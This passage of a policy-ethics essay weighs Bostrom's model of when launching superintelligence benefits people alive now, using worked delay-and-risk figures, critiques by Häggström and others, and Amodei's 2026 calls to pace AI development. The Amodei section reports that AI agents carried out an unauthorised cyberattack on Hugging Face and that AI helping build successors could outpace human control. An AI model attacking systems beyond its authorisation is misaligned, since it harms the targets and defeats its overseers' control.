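Some people who favour faster development reject the special weight that these arguments give to extinction. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* is the source of the idea that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing, medicine or war. But someone can believe that human extinction would be uniquely bad without accepting Bostrom's estimates of how many people might live in space, so rejecting those estimates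 doesn't remove the case for waiting.

### A ten-year wait

An example, which is not Bostrom's, shows where the reasons diverge. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk that superintelligence kills everyone from 10% to 9% and, for now, that nothing else threatens humanity during those years.

| What counts | Launch now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion: expected share of a billion-year future | 90% | Almost exactly 91% | Wait |
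| Conservation: chance that humanity survives | 90% | 91% | Wait |
| People alive now: chance of reaching a 1,400-year life | 90% | 71% | Launch |

Under the expansion argument, a ten-year delay hardly matters in a future of a billion years. Many people die during that decade, as in every decade, but others are born who can continue the languages, the sciences and everything else a conservationist thinks worth keeping.

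People alive now do much worse by waiting. At a death rate of one in forty a year, about 22% of them die before the launch, so their chance of reaching the long life is 71% (0.78 × 91%). Waiting would not be worth it to them even if it removed the risk completely. At the world's actual death rate, about 7.3% would die during the decade, and their chance of reaching the long life would be 84%. They should still prefer to launch without waiting, unless waiting could bring the risk below about 4%.

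Other dangers could change the first two conclusions if a successful superintelligence would protect humanity from them, since waiting would prolong humanity's exposure. In that case, the gain from waiting disappears once their combined extinction risk reaches about 1.1% over the decade. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about 7.4% over a century, or roughly 0.8% over ten years, so waiting is still better, but only slightly. If the delay cut the risk from superintelligence by only half a percentage point, both the expansion argument and the conservation argument would favour launching.

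### What people alive now care about

Some of Bostrom's critics object that besides long lives for themselves, people alive now want their children to live well and the world to go on after them. Bostrom thinks concerns for family might roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers.

This reply covers only relatives who are already alive. A wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out in the same way. It gives people a reason to avoid a dangerous launch even if they would risk their own lives, though it can also be a reason to launch if superintelligence would protect humanity from other threats. When critics raised the point, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said they belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

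How much a wish for humanity to survive changes the risk a person should accept depends partly on discounting. Suppose a woman values humanity's survival as much as her own remaining life, and humanity would be safe if nobody built superintelligence. Without discounting, the wish lowers the highest risk she should accept from building it only from 97% to 94%, because the prospect of 1,400 years of life outweighs almost everything else. With a 3% discount rate, it lowers that risk from 44% to 28%. To bring the risk down to 10%, she would have to value humanity's survival about six times as much as her remaining life with discounting, or about 300 times as much without it.

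A little concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. In the undiscounted case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, waiting nine years gives people an average of 774 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that most of Bostrom's analysis is based on people's well-being rather than their preferences. He expects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for a life of a thousand years, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks most people would find the question absurd. That is a guess, but Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.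 Some of Bostrom's models allow for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, which lengthens the waits but does not radically change the results.

Häggström also thinks that nobody should take this gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by pointing out that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever must decide. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis but, unlike a patient offered surgery, nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that killed everyone.

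Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of disaster could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His model therefore gives the same value to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest the long life. Both leave life expectancy at 42 years, slightly more than the 40 we have now. Almost everyone would call the second launch a monstrous crime. Yet the first is worse for humanity, because the second leaves 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone depended on the same difference, which a calculation of life expectancy leaves out.

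Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people would object to the inequality between the victims and the survivors. The inequality is a good reason to find the massacre especially repellent. The moral distinction is less convincing for a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone, since the company would be doing much more than allowing progress to continue.

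Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work is “a kind of deniability clause”, which lets him answer anyone who objects to the reckless conclusions by saying that they merely follow from an assumption. Bostrom has said that he would not, all things considered, endorse a perspective limited to people alive now, but that it may form part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. Philosophers often work this way, and Bostrom clearly states what he leaves out. However, the paper's abstract opens by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery without limiting the comparison to that perspective, so a reader who remembers only the comparison could easily take it as advice for humanity.

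### Calls to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the call to slow AI that drew the most attention in September 2026, begins with the same hope as Bostrom's paper. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues that developers must improve their systems more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

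Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for humans to understand and control. The second is that OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. Days earlier, Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". These dangers threaten people alive now, so someone can take them seriously without any view about the value of future generations.

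Amodei says that “even an extra year or two” could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time well (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Suppose the risk is 10% and only people alive now count, without discounting. In Bostrom's model, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 5.5%. At the world's actual death rate, bringing it below 8.8% would be enough. If Amodei is right about how much a short delay can reduce the risk, people who care only about their own lifespans should want one too.

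Amodei and Bostrom still disagree about when to slow down. Bostrom would generally move quickly until a system is ready to launch, because he expects safety research to progress fastest from that point. Amodei wants to slow down before AI systems reach critical levels of capability, and he calls current systems “an almost endless gold mine of insight” into building AI well. They disagree largely about which systems researchers can learn the most from. If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's systems, even someone who considers only the interests of people alive now has less reason to rush to the next ones.

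In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and on how societies govern them, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Bostrom's model allows the risk to change, but it takes the speed of safety research as given. Speeding up that research can help more than lengthening the delay. If the risk starts at 50%, and better research makes it fall by half each year instead of by 5%, the best wait for people alive now, without discounting the future, drops from nine years to four, and the risk at launch drops from 32% to 3%.
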